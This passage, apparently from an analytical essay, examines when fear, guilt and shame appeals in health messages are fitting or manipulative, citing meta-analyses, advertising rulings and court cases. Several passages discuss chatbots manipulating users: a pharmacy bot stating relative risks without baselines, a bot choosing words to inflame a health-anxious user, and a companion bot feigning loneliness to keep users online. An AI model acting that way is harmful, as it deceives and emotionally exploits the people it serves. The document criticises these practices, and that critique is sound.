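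On this view, a feeling justifies a conclusion only as far as the feeling is itself justified. When the prophet Jonah warned the people of Nineveh that destruction was coming, their fear justified changing their ways only as far as they had reason to believe him. The feeling also adds no evidence of its own. In an example Dow takes from the philosopher Michael Brady, a bull's sharp horns and rapid advance are good reason to think it dangerous, but your fear is not a further reason. A reader of B who thinks "I'm terrified, so it must be serious" is therefore reasoning badly, and should go back to the figures.

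An appeal to fear may belong alongside the figures even if it adds no evidence. Dow argues this partly on grounds of fairness, since a rule that persuasion must be dispassionate would favour white, middle-class men and push aside people who speak more emotionally. That is a reason to tolerate emotional speech, but it doesn't show that the emotion is useful. A better reason is that people can know a fact without taking it in. A man may know for weeks that his brother is dead before he begins to grieve. When the grief comes, he learns nothing new, yet he understands his situation better than he did.

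### Fitting, useful and kind

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have done the most to distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel. They call confusing the two the "moralistic fallacy". D'Arms gave examples in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. A cutting joke about your friend may be funny even though you shouldn't laugh. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should not feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, but the wound is still disgusting.

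It is easy to make the same mistake about health messages. Text C, with its false one-in-five figure, may frighten people into taking a test that saves some of their lives. That is a reason to want them frightened, but their risk is still one in a hundred. Conversely, it may be cruel to frighten a patient the night before an operation, but that doesn't make the operation any less dangerous.

### Kind, strength and relevance

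An emotion fits its object if it is of the right kind and the right strength. Fear is the right kind of response to a tumour, but anger is not, because the tumour has wronged nobody. Mild unease is too weak a response to a tumour that is probably fatal, and panic is too strong a response to a harmless mole.

A fitting emotion gives a reason for a choice only if it is also relevant to that choice. Suppose a clinic accurately described those hard deaths and then offered a test that did nothing to prevent them. The fear would fit the disease but give no reason to book the test. The test in the example does help, but the reason to book it is the four deaths in a thousand that it prevents, not all ten.

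Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are a good test of these conditions because most smokers already know that smoking can kill them. Blumenthal-Barby defends putting such pictures on cigarette packets, but doesn't ask whether the fear they cause is accurate. She guesses that most people would endorse being influenced this way, or at least not object. She adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has a duty to protect public health, cannot reason with every smoker, and is countering advertisements that also persuade without argument. But she concedes that the public might see the pictures as the scare tactics of an overbearing agency, and she wants officials to test for this first.

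By the three conditions, fear is the right kind of response, and the picture appears just when someone is deciding whether to buy or light a cigarette. Strength is less certain, because a photograph of a diseased lung shows how bad the outcome is and not how likely. For someone who has smoked daily for years the danger is great, and the picture may bring her fear closer to what she already believes. For someone who smokes one cigarette at a wedding it could easily do the opposite. A picture that mainly disgusts is harder to defend, since the smoker may be reacting to the photograph and not to anything likely to happen to her. (Whether such pictures make people quit is a separate question.)

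The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat appeals to the Golden Rule as inherently manipulative. These appeals work through imagination, which poses a problem for Dow's view that a thought we merely entertain cannot justify a conclusion. For example, a girl who imagines someone pulling her hair knows that nobody is pulling it. The likely solution is that the imagined pain leads her to a belief she does accept, that having his hair pulled hurts her brother as it would hurt her, and her sympathy is for him.

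An appeal to imagine yourself in someone else's place fails when the two of you differ, as when a man who loves surprise parties throws one for a friend who dreads them. It can also arouse an emotion that is appropriate but irrelevant to the question. Aristotle observed that a listener who sympathises with a defendant will tend to think he committed no crime, or a trivial one. A juror who imagines herself in the defendant's place may feel sympathy that he fully deserves, and that sympathy may be relevant to his sentence, but not to whether he committed the crime.

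### "Doubles your risk"

A writer can make readers more afraid than the facts warrant without writing anything false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hay fever tablet doubles the risk of a certain heart problem. If the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, there is one extra case for every 10,000 people who take the tablet. If it rises from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, there are 1,000 extra cases. A pharmacy's chatbot could truthfully write "This tablet doubles your risk" in either case.

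Readers who see only that sentence have the same grounds for fear in either case, and will presumably be about equally afraid, even though the added danger is a thousand times greater in the second. A fear that suits the second case is far too strong for the first. Readers have to guess the missing starting figure, and many will assume it is large because someone thought it necessary to warn them.

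A writer can use the same trick with the screening figures. If the test cuts deaths from ten in a thousand to six, the writer can say that it lowers the risk by 40 per cent, or that skipping it raises the risk by two thirds. Both statements are as true as "four fewer deaths in a thousand", but they sound much more alarming.

Blumenthal-Barby describes a physician who knows that relative risks sway people more than absolute ones. To get a high-risk patient to take the preventive drug tamoxifen, the physician tells her how her chance of breast cancer compares with that of most women. Blumenthal-Barby objects that the physician isn't helping the patient decide by her own values and goals. The patient's fear may still fit her risk, which really is high. But if she hears only a relative figure, whether her fear fits depends on the starting risk she happens to imagine. Giving both the starting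 and the final figure, as A and B do, takes one more line.

### Selection, scale and sensitivity

A sender could also mislead people using only fitting fears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of every 1,000 people screened, 50 get a false alarm and 2 have an operation they didn't need. B makes its reader afraid of the cancer but not of the needless operation. Her fear may be exactly right, but she still leans further towards booking than the facts support. The natural reply is to apply the conditions to her whole response to the choice, and not to each feeling separately. By that standard both B and A fall short, because both leave out these facts. No message can include everything, so a workable rule is that an omission matters if the missing fact would noticeably change how strongly a reasonable reader leans. The needless operations probably meet that test, since there are two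 for every four deaths prevented.

A deeper problem with the condition about strength is that nobody has a scale for it. D'Arms himself denies that we could measure danger first and then match fear to it. You can choke on a cherry, but eating cherries isn't dangerous. Two parents may agree on how likely a child is to get concussion from heading a football and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. D'Arms thinks they are disagreeing about whether it merits fear. An emotionless alien would be baffled by their disagreement, because it would just adjust its behavior to the odds.

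Clarke and Rawling, in *True Blame*, raise a related difficulty about blame. One person's blame can be much greater than another's even though both represent the offence in the same way. If a fitting reaction is just an accurate one, it is hard to say why the excessive blame is unfitting. Olson (2023), reviewing D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism*, complains that they leave it obscure how anyone could come to know what is fitting.

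These gaps in the theory are real, but they matter less in practice than one might expect. We can compare how much fear two risks deserve without being able to measure it. Nobody knows exactly how much fear a 1 in 10,000 risk of an illness deserves, but it deserves less than a 1 in 10 risk of the same illness. C exaggerates twentyfold, so it fails on any sensible scale. The comparison can't settle whether B's adjectives are slightly too strong, and reasonable people will continue to disagree about that.

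Readers also react differently to B. One person puts it aside and books an appointment, while another, who nursed her father through this cancer, doesn't sleep for a week. Pál-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that whether an emotion fits depends on what the person feeling it cares about. If so, B might arouse a fitting fear in one reader and an unfitting one in another. D'Arms and Jacobson's view leaves more room to call a fear excessive no matter who feels it. Olson mentions their example of people who are terrified of flying although they know that a car crash is much more likely. Such cases also show that accurate figures don't guarantee a proportionate fear.

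Dow would judge senders by the grounds they offer, because speakers have little control over how an audience reacts. This seems fair for a leaflet, whose writer can only picture a typical reader, but it is too lenient for a chatbot whose user has told it that she has panic attacks about her health. A sender who foresees that true words will cause wildly disproportionate fear, and chooses them for that reason, is exploiting the reader's fear much as the sender of C does.

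### Feelings the speaker does not share

Noggle reports two conditions that the political theorist Keith Dowding set in 2018 for an appeal to emotion to be neither coercive nor manipulative. Whatever arouses the feeling in the listener must also have aroused it in the speaker, and the feelings the speaker expresses must be genuine. A politician breaks the first condition if he fears immigrants because they may one day vote for the other party, but gets voters to fear them as potential criminals.

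Sincerity doesn't guarantee that an emotion fits. A man who sincerely panics about a risk of 1 in 10,000 can spread his panic to his neighbours while meeting both conditions. An appeal can also be fair without being sincere. An oncologist who has given the same warning two thousand times may feel nothing when she gives it again, but her patient still has good reason to be afraid. Dowding can accept this second case because he offers the conditions as enough to rule out manipulation, not as a definition of it. *The trouble with being earnest* (2006) raises a wider doubt about whether faith in sincerity improves political deliberation or leads people to undervalue other ways of communicating.

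Suppose a companion chatbot tells its user, "I'll miss you." If the system feels nothing, the message fails Dowding's conditions because the emotion it expresses is not genuine. Noggle objects that political messages often have many authors, so it is unclear whose attitudes count. It is also unclear whose attitudes count for the chatbot's message, but that hardly helps to defend it, since the managers who approved the character and the staff who wrote its instructions don't miss this user either. If the company wants her back for longer sessions, it resembles the politician, who has one reason for his fear and gives voters another.

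Even if an AI system can have feelings, the message gives the user little reason to believe that this one misses her. When a friend says he'll miss her, his words are evidence, because friends don't usually say that to everyone who leaves. A language model trained or instructed to produce affectionate goodbyes would write the same words whether or not it felt anything. The user's pity might happen to be accurate, but she would have no good grounds for it.

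It is fair to defend a chatbot character that makes a user feel pity on the grounds that she knows it is a character, just as nobody accuses Tolstoy of manipulation for making readers pity Anna Karenina. But this defence doesn't cover acting on the pity. A user who stays online so that the chatbot won't be lonely is no longer treating it as fiction, whereas a reader stays up for another chapter to find out what happens, not to keep Anna company.

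If the sincerity condition is applied strictly, though, a great deal of harmless machine writing fails it. A chatbot that answers a description of a new lump with "That's worrying, please see a doctor this week" may not be worried at all, but the lump is still a good reason for worry. When the grounds for the user's emotion lie in the world, as with the lump, she can check them, and the speaker's own feelings don't matter. But with "I'll miss you" and text F's "It's so lonely here when you go", the speaker's supposed feeling is the only ground, so if the speaker doesn't have it, the user has been given no reason to stay.

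## Fear in warnings and campaigns

A fear appeal tries to change people's behavior by making them afraid of what will happen if they don't change it. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the typical fear appeal as a warning that something very bad will happen to people who don't follow the recommendation. Most fear appeals also offer a way to avoid the harm, such as a vaccine or a phone number for smokers who want to quit. Text B is a fear appeal because of the deaths it describes, and Text C is one because of the number it gives.

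A warning tells people about a danger but need not frighten anyone. "Contents may be hot" on a paper cup is a warning, and so is text A. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer security messages, treats a fear appeal as a warning intended to evoke fear. A robber who makes a threat controls whether the harm happens, whereas a doctor who says that smoking will kill you does not. Psychologists who study fear appeals use the word "threat" differently, to mean the danger that the message describes.

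### Controlling the danger or the fear

Frightening people does not always make them act. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay, and the most frightening lecture changed the habits of the fewest students. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified. Some listeners stop paying attention or become hostile to the speaker, while others forget the message or tell themselves that the danger is small.

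Many other studies found that more frightening messages persuaded people better. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed a theory to explain both results, the extended parallel process model. It describes what happens when someone reads a frightening message:

1. She judges the threat. How bad would it be, and how likely is it to happen to her? If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the process ends.
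2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges her ability to avert it. Would the recommended action work, and could she carry it out?
3. If she believes that she can avert the danger, she tries to control the danger. She thinks about it and does what the message recommends.
4. If she doubts that she can, she tries to control her fear. She puts the message out of her mind, denies the risk or gets angry with whoever sent it.

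Witte held that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their beliefs about the danger and about their power to avert it lead them to accept it. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* concludes that a fear appeal can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

Text B gives its reader grounds for each judgement in the first step by describing the deaths and how common they are. Its figures also show that the test works to some extent. Whether the reader can take the test depends on her life. A woman who cares for a disabled husband and can't leave him alone gets the same description of operations and morphine as everyone else, but no way to act on it. According to the model, she is likely to reject the message, and a more vivid description would make that more likely.

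The model is hard to test. It predicts that people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when the perceived threat outweighs their perceived ability to act, but nobody has a common scale for the two. A defender can therefore explain any result afterward by saying that frightened people who acted must have felt able to, and that those who didn't must have felt helpless. A fair test has to vary perceived threat and perceived ability in advance.

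### Whether fear appeals work

In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with a group that received a less frightening message or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

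Fear appeals worked better when the message included advice on how to protect oneself, when it depicted the danger as severe and likely, and when the recommended action was something people do once, such as booking a test, instead of a daily habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2013, using much stricter criteria. They accepted only experiments that separately varied the threat and people's ability to act, by testing more and less frightening messages with and without good instructions. The experiments also had to measure what people did, not just what they said they would do. Only six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had been led to feel able to act, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Strengthening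 people's sense that they could act had a larger effect, 0.71, but only when the threat was high.

There are only six studies, so one or two new ones could shift the result. But they measured behavior, which matters most to a health service, whereas much of the larger meta-analysis rests on attitudes and intentions. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at whether a message contained a statement about how to act, not whether its readers felt able to act. A woman who can't leave her husband may read "Reply to book" and still feel unable to act.

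Newer research has not filled the gap. A 2024 systematic review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for more information. Only one of the articles, by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 13 experiments with 3,044 people, similarly found that threatening messages frightened people but had no clear effect on their driving.

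At least one message has also reportedly backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show parents what vaccines prevent, made people more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

Some opponents of fear appeals argue that positive messages work better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. This is weaker evidence against fear appeals than it seems, because a message can mention a loss without frightening anyone, as in "If you don't floss, you may need a filling."

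Experts still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which campaigns against drug abuse, thinks they don't work. On this evidence, B would probably make more readers intend to book than A would, but it is uncertain whether more of them would turn up. An unscrupulous sender also has a motive to write C, since research shows that messages work better when they make the danger look likely.

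### Lives, distress and trust

The ethical case for fear appeals is that they may save lives. Suppose an agency sends B to 10,000 people, and 500 people who would have ignored A take the test. The test prevents four deaths per thousand people tested over ten years, so B saves two lives. However, all 10,000 people read about tumours and morphine, although about 9,900 of them would never have died of this cancer. If most of them feel uneasy for ten minutes and then get on with their day, saving two lives seems well worth their unease.

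The distress isn't spread so evenly, however. Someone who buried her sister last month may find B very distressing. And if everyone who responds to B would also have responded to A, the agency has upset people for nothing. An agency that justifies frightening people by the lives it saves should therefore test whether B works better, by sending A to some people and B to others and comparing how many in each group turn up.

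Fear is also hardest on people who can't do what the message asks. In a pandemic, a warehouse worker who shares a small flat with five relatives can be as terrified as anyone else but still can't keep two metres from them. Frightening him further is cruel, and if Witte is right, it is also likely to make him stop listening. It is better to help him follow the advice, with sick pay or somewhere to isolate. In the screening case, the agency could offer a home test or an evening appointment before it tries more frightening language.

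Trust is the biggest concern with C. A reader who later learns how low her risk really was has good reason to discount the agency's next warning, which may be true. An agency that counts only this year's bookings will miss this loss of trust. B carries less of this risk because its claims hold up when checked, although people may still resent its tone. An agency can also lose trust by reassuring people about a danger that turns out to be grave.

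### The British advisory paper of March 2020

On 22 March 2020, the day before the British government announced its first lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government, set out ways to get people to keep their distance. *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) covered nine broad approaches, from education to coercion. Under "persuasion", the advisers wrote that a substantial number of people still did not feel personally threatened enough, perhaps because few people in their age group were dying. They recommended using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to make complacent people feel more personally threatened. They added that such messages must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat, as Witte's model would suggest. A copy that later became a UK Covid-19 Inquiry exhibit, *Evaluation of options for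 increasing social distancing* (2023), is marked as restricted to the government and its scientific advisers.

Critics saw the recommendation as proof that officials had set out to scare the public into obedience. The journalist Laura Dodsworth made this case in her book *A State of Fear* (2021). Gary Sidley, a retired clinical psychologist, and a group of colleagues complained to the British Psychological Society that it was unethical to frighten people without their consent. Simon Ruda, who helped found the government's "nudge unit", wrote in 2022 that the worst mistake of the response was conveying so much fear to the public.

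The advisers' defenders can point out that infections were rising steeply, that delay would lead to more deaths, and that someone who doesn't take a deadly virus seriously is making a mistake that a warning can correct. The advisers cited evidence from Hong Kong that people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance. They proposed raising the sense of threat only among complacent people, as one measure among many, and they didn't write the government's advertisements.

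Whether it was fitting to increase people's sense of "personal" threat depended on their own risk. A healthy 25-year-old who felt safe because few people her age were dying was largely right about her own risk, so more fear for herself would not have been fitting. She still had a strong reason to stay at home, because she might infect her grandmother, and the advisers also recommended messages about protecting others. For a complacent 75-year-old, more fear for himself would have matched his danger.

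There is a serious objection to using television for a measure meant only for the complacent. A national campaign can't easily be limited to them, and it also reaches people who are already too frightened to open a window. The need for the measure also faded quickly. On 1 April, SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) described adherence as high. This doesn't show that fear was responsible, because lockdown had become law in the meantime.

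### Rules for advertisers

In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for non-broadcast advertisements, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Rule 4.2 of the code forbids causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and CAP's *Fear and distress* explains that encouraging prudent behaviour can be one. The rule also forbids excessive fear, even when there is a good reason for it, and shocking claims or images used merely to attract attention. The code for television and radio, written by CAP's sister committee BCAP, also forbids exploiting the audience's fears or superstitions.

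Several of the ASA's rulings concern advertisers who sell protection against the danger they describe:

- In 2022 it accepted an advertisement for fire safety products that asked whether readers had ever crawled out of a burning house or lost a loved one in a fire. Some people would find this distressing, but the product justified it.
- In the same year it ruled against a health insurer that had called the National Health Service "at breaking point" and warned that any condition "could quickly worsen". The advertisement dwelt on the worst cases and made sweeping claims without explaining them.
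- In 2023 it ruled against a supplement that the seller claimed could prevent memory loss. The advertisements encouraged readers to check themselves for symptoms that almost everyone has at some time, and pressed them to act quickly to prevent Alzheimer's disease.
- In 2019 it allowed a mailing that warned companies of penalties for not enrolling their staff in a pension. The law required them to do it, and the penalties were real.

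Under these rulings, the private clinic could probably send B. The danger is real, the test reduces it and, unlike the insurer, the clinic gives the figures. However, B describes only the deaths, so the ASA might think it dwells on the worst cases. C would break the rule both by exaggerating the risk and by misleading readers.

The agency's position is less clear. CAP's code doesn't cover official notices from public authorities, and a screening reminder may count as one. If so, the public body that most readers trust could be exempt from a rule that applies to the clinic. It would still answer to ministers and courts, and its doctors to their professional codes, but nobody could complain to the ASA about its wording.

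The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals more narrowly with false fears. It blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not show that they affected anyone's decision. Item 12 bans materially inaccurate claims about the nature and extent of the risk to the personal security of consumers or their families if they don't buy the product. This would cover, for example, a burglar-alarm seller who falsely claims that there is a wave of break-ins. Britain kept an equivalent ban after leaving the EU.

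If the clinic charges for its test, C fits item 12 except perhaps for the phrase "personal security", which suggests burglary or fire more than cancer. If a court read the phrase that narrowly, the directive's general ban on misleading consumers would still apply to the clinic. B is safe under item 12 because it is accurate. A true claim like "doubles your risk" that leaves out the starting risk is probably safe under item 12 too, although the general ban might prohibit it.

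Being a public body doesn't by itself exempt the agency from the directive. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German public health insurance fund counted as a trader under the directive. But item 12 covers only claims about the risk of not *purchasing* something, and an agency that offers a free test isn't selling anything.

### Cigarette warnings in American courts

American judges have argued for more than a decade about whether a frightening picture can be a statement of fact. In 2009 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require colour pictures on cigarette packets alongside nine new written warnings. The FDA published its first set of nine pictures in 2011, with the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, and tobacco companies sued. They objected that the government was forcing them to spread its message, which the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts.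 In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court had set a lenient test that lets the government make businesses disclose information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

In the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), two of the three judges held that the pictures failed this test. They called the pictures "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and to browbeat people into quitting. They wrote that a picture of a woman crying gave no information about health, and that a picture of a man smoking through a hole in his throat might lead viewers to think that smokers commonly need that operation. They then applied a stricter test and found no evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA had surveyed 18,000 people, partly to see which warnings made them feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid". But the judges considered it speculation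 that people who think more about quitting will actually quit. This gap between intention and behaviour is also a problem for research on fear appeals.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven warnings and pictures that were more clinical. This time it said the purpose was to help people understand the risks, not to cut smoking. A Texas court struck the rule down, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024). "A fact does not become 'value-laden' merely because the fact drives a reaction," the judges wrote. They compared the pictures to those in a medical textbook and pointed out that each came with a written warning that made its meaning clear.

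Both courts could be right about the pictures they were judging, since a crying woman shows that somebody is sad, whereas a realistic picture of a diseased organ shows what the disease does. The judges in 2024 had the better general argument, because a true statement is no less true when it arouses emotion. But they used "factual" in an odd sense, to mean a claim that evidence could prove false, even if it exaggerates. They treated accuracy as part of the separate question of whether the claim is controversial. Text C would therefore count as factual, since anyone with the figures can refute it, and would have to fail the test for being controversial instead.

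The pictures are still not on the packets, for legal reasons unrelated to fear. In August 2025 a federal court in Georgia threw out the 2020 rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data while drafting it. On 18 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld an order postponing the rule in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026), because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven. That ruling is preliminary, and the FDA has appealed against the Georgia decision to the Eleventh Circuit. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), graphic warnings are unlikely to be compulsory for the foreseeable future.

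An American health agency could still send B itself. The judges who rejected the first pictures in 2012 accepted that the government may use shock and shame in its own campaigns against smoking. The constitutional question would arise only if the agency ordered private clinics to print B on their own leaflets.

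## Shame and guilt

Text D criticizes the reader, whereas a fear appeal warns of a danger. "We wrote to you in March and you still haven't booked" is about something she failed to do, which psychologists associate with guilt. "What sort of parent takes that risk with a family at home?" is about the kind of person she is, which they associate with shame.

### Guilt, shame, embarrassment and stigma

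Guilt is a painful feeling about something one has done, while shame is about oneself. A man who misses his daughter's school play feels guilty if he dwells on having missed it, and ashamed if he concludes that he is a useless father. Embarrassment, which he would feel if he went to the play but sat in another family's seats, is milder and usually happens only in front of other people.

Stigma is a way of treating people, not a feeling. In *The stigmatization dilemma in public health policy*, Ploug, Holm and Gjerris adopt a five-part analysis of it: people label a difference, attach a negative stereotype to it, separate "them" from "us", and take away the labelled group's status, which they can do only if they hold more power. Someone can suffer stigma without feeling ashamed, as when an employer refuses to hire a smoker who is happy to smoke.

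According to the usual account, guilty people try to repair the harm, while ashamed people try to hide. Someone who thinks she did one bad thing can apologise for it, but if she thinks she is a bad person, she has no specific wrong to put right. Embarrassed people avoid the situation, which can keep them from having medical tests that involve undressing. People who face stigma often conceal whatever attracts it. Voigt (2013), in *If you smoke, you stink*, reports that stigma may lead smokers to hide their habit and make them less likely to seek help with quitting.

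One event often causes both guilt and shame, and much of the research relies on what people remember or imagine feeling. The psychologist Brian Lickel and colleagues found in 2014 that shame was a better predictor than guilt of people's wish to change themselves. The prospect of exposure can also change what people do. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a list of which neighbours had voted in past elections, and promised an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8 per cent in that group and 29.7 per cent among people who got no letter. This effect may not extend to giving up nicotine, which takes far longer than the hour needed to vote.

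### Whether guilt appeals work

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants. Guilt appeals had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which would put the average recipient above about 58 per cent of the comparison group. This average overstates their persuasive effect because it counts feeling guilty as an outcome. The effect on behaviour was 0.16.

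Blame seems to weaken the appeal. Messages that only described someone's suffering had an effect of 0.36, while those that also blamed the reader had an effect of 0.08. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may dispute or excuse their part in the harm. Messages that recommended a way to make amends did better than those that didn't, but only three studies left the recommendation out. When the analysis considered all such factors together, the difference for blame was only marginally significant, and the difference for amends was not significant.

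There are other reasons for caution. Only two of the studies concerned health, and their average effect was about zero. The four unpublished studies also had an average effect near zero, compared with 0.22 for the published ones. Peng and colleagues found no statistical sign that journals had favoured positive results, but that gap leaves some doubt.

This evidence counts against D, which accuses its reader. A gentler message, such as "Your family would want you to have this test. Reply to book," might work at least as well without insulting anyone.

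### The dispute over stigmatising smokers

Health agencies have tried for decades to make smoking less acceptable, a strategy called denormalisation. Voigt describes an advertisement from Britain's National Health Service in which a man in a bar approaches a young woman, leans in to speak, looks disgusted and excuses himself. The caption is "If you smoke, you stink", and the film gives no information about health. An Australian advertisement shows a small boy crying in a railway station after losing sight of his mother, and asks smokers to imagine him losing her for life. This second advertisement is closer to guilt because it concerns what a mother's smoking may do to her child, whereas the first attacks smokers as unpleasant to be near.

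During the HIV epidemic, public health officials came to see stigma as harmful to public health because people who feared it avoided testing and treatment. In *Stigma and the ethics of public health* (2008), Ronald Bayer questioned whether stigma is always harmful. He argued that if it reduces smoking, it may be unfair in the short run but still greatly benefit the smokers it burdens, as well as the people it keeps from starting. In earlier work with Jennifer Stuber, he had distinguished policies that cause discomfort from those that cause isolation and severe embarrassment, and restrictions on where people may smoke from restrictions on smokers' right to work.

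Some evidence supports him. Voigt cites a study of smokers in four countries in which those who perceived more disapproval were more likely to have quit eight months later. Another study estimated that if Americans everywhere disapproved of smoking as much as Californians do, consumption would fall by 15 per cent, about as much as if a pack cost $1.17 more. Neither result shows that stigma was the cause, since smokers who are about to quit may notice disapproval more, and places where more people disapprove of smoking also tend to tax and restrict it. Even if stigma reduces smoking, it may not change other behaviour. Ploug and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may not lead obese people to change their diet or exercise habits.

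The legal scholar Scott Burris replied that Bayer was wrong to treat stigma as a matter of degree. In *Stigma, ethics and policy*, Burris (2008) calls stigmatising even very harmful behaviour a "losing public health practice". He does not object to making smoking look uncool or making people afraid of it, but he thinks stigma differs in kind from ordinary disapproval because it is cruel and dehumanises people.

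Voigt doubts that campaigns can stay on the right side of this line. Smokers in one study said that smoking bans made them feel like "lepers", and in another study 38 per cent agreed that most people think less of a smoker. Much of the dispute is about the word "stigma", as the title of Bayer's rejoinder, *What means this thing called stigma?*, suggests. Bayer seems right that stigma comes in degrees, since people can lose a little status or a lot, but that doesn't establish that officials should use it. Ploug and colleagues accept that stigma varies in strength and still reject it as a deliberate tool in almost every case, because nobody can estimate the harm to individuals well enough to weigh it against the benefit.

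The burden also falls unequally. Smoking is most common among people with low incomes, so a campaign against smokers adds to the troubles of people who already have many. If richer smokers respond by quitting and poorer ones don't, the gap in health widens too. The evidence on who feels the stigma most is mixed. In some poor neighbourhoods nearly everyone smokes and nobody minds, but smokers there still meet employers and doctors from outside who may disapprove. According to *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a study of Norwegian data, the stigma falls especially on smokers who want to quit but haven't yet managed to.

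Stigma can also affect medical care. *Exploring Attitudes to Lung Cancer Screening in England* analysed online comments on the announcement of a national screening programme. More than 100 commenters stigmatised smokers, and some considered lung cancer self-inflicted and smokers less deserving of treatment. People who write angry comments under news stories aren't a representative sample of the public, but smokers read those comments too. In *As for stigma?*, an interview study about lung cancer screening, one participant wouldn't have told the next-door neighbour about going for the test. Another called the stigma from anti-smoking measures "a necessary evil".

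In 2004, Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon raised the related objection that health campaigns stressing personal responsibility can leave people who don't follow the advice feeling that their illness is their own fault. Voigt explains that self-blame can make change even harder and may deter people from asking for help. If the woman who can't leave her disabled husband alone received D, she would have to cope with that blame too.

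*Stigmatization and Denormalization as Public Health Policies* adds that a campaign portraying smokers as disgusting also works on non-smokers, by playing on their disgust and their wish to feel superior. They become pleased with themselves for not smoking and less inclined to ask how they could improve their own conduct. This harm is harder to measure than the others, and probably smaller, but it means that a stigma campaign may manipulate even people who have never smoked.

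The closest case to D is shaming people who decline to learn about their own risk of disease. *Stigmatization of Not-Knowing as a Public Health Tool* (2021) does not rule out every form of this but urges great caution, because such information can lead to overdiagnosis and worry. Someone who declines may also have thought about the choice more carefully than the person who shames her.

### Deserved guilt

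The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips among ordinary manipulative tactics, but notes that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about something she is inclined to do if it is seriously immoral. Suppose a man has had five drinks and is about to drive his children home. His sister says, "If you kill one of them, it will have been to save a taxi fare." He feels terrible, as she intended, and hands over the keys. Few people would say that she manipulated him.

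The trickery account explains this easily, because the brother's guilt fits what he was about to do. The pressure account explains it less easily, because the sister made it painful for him to refuse. Its defenders could reply that she only made him notice a drawback his plan already had, whereas threatening to sulk for a month would have added a new one.

Deserved guilt can still be used to manipulate. If the sister brings up that evening a year later to get a loan, her brother's guilt may be entirely deserved, but it has nothing to do with whether he should lend her money.

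D does badly by this standard. Some of its readers forgot to book and might reasonably feel a little guilty. Others considered the false alarms and decided against the test, or have no way of getting to the clinic, and they have done nothing wrong. The sender doesn't know which readers are which. Even for a reader who forgot, one unbooked test doesn't show what sort of parent she is. D is therefore manipulative towards most of its readers even on the trickery account, unless its sender sincerely believes that they deserve the shame.

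### Confirmshaming

Confirmshaming means wording the option to decline so that choosing it feels shameful. For example, an online shop might offer a discount in return for an email address, with buttons that read "Yes, give me 10% off" and "No thanks, I enjoy wasting money". To decline, the customer has to click on a false statement about herself. A health service could do the same to text A by changing its last line to "Reply YES to book, or NO if your health doesn't matter to you."

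Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults. Strahilevitz (2022) explains in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* that the researchers weighted the samples to match the online population in race, age, gender, region and education. After answering questions for ten minutes, participants received an offer of identity-theft protection. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

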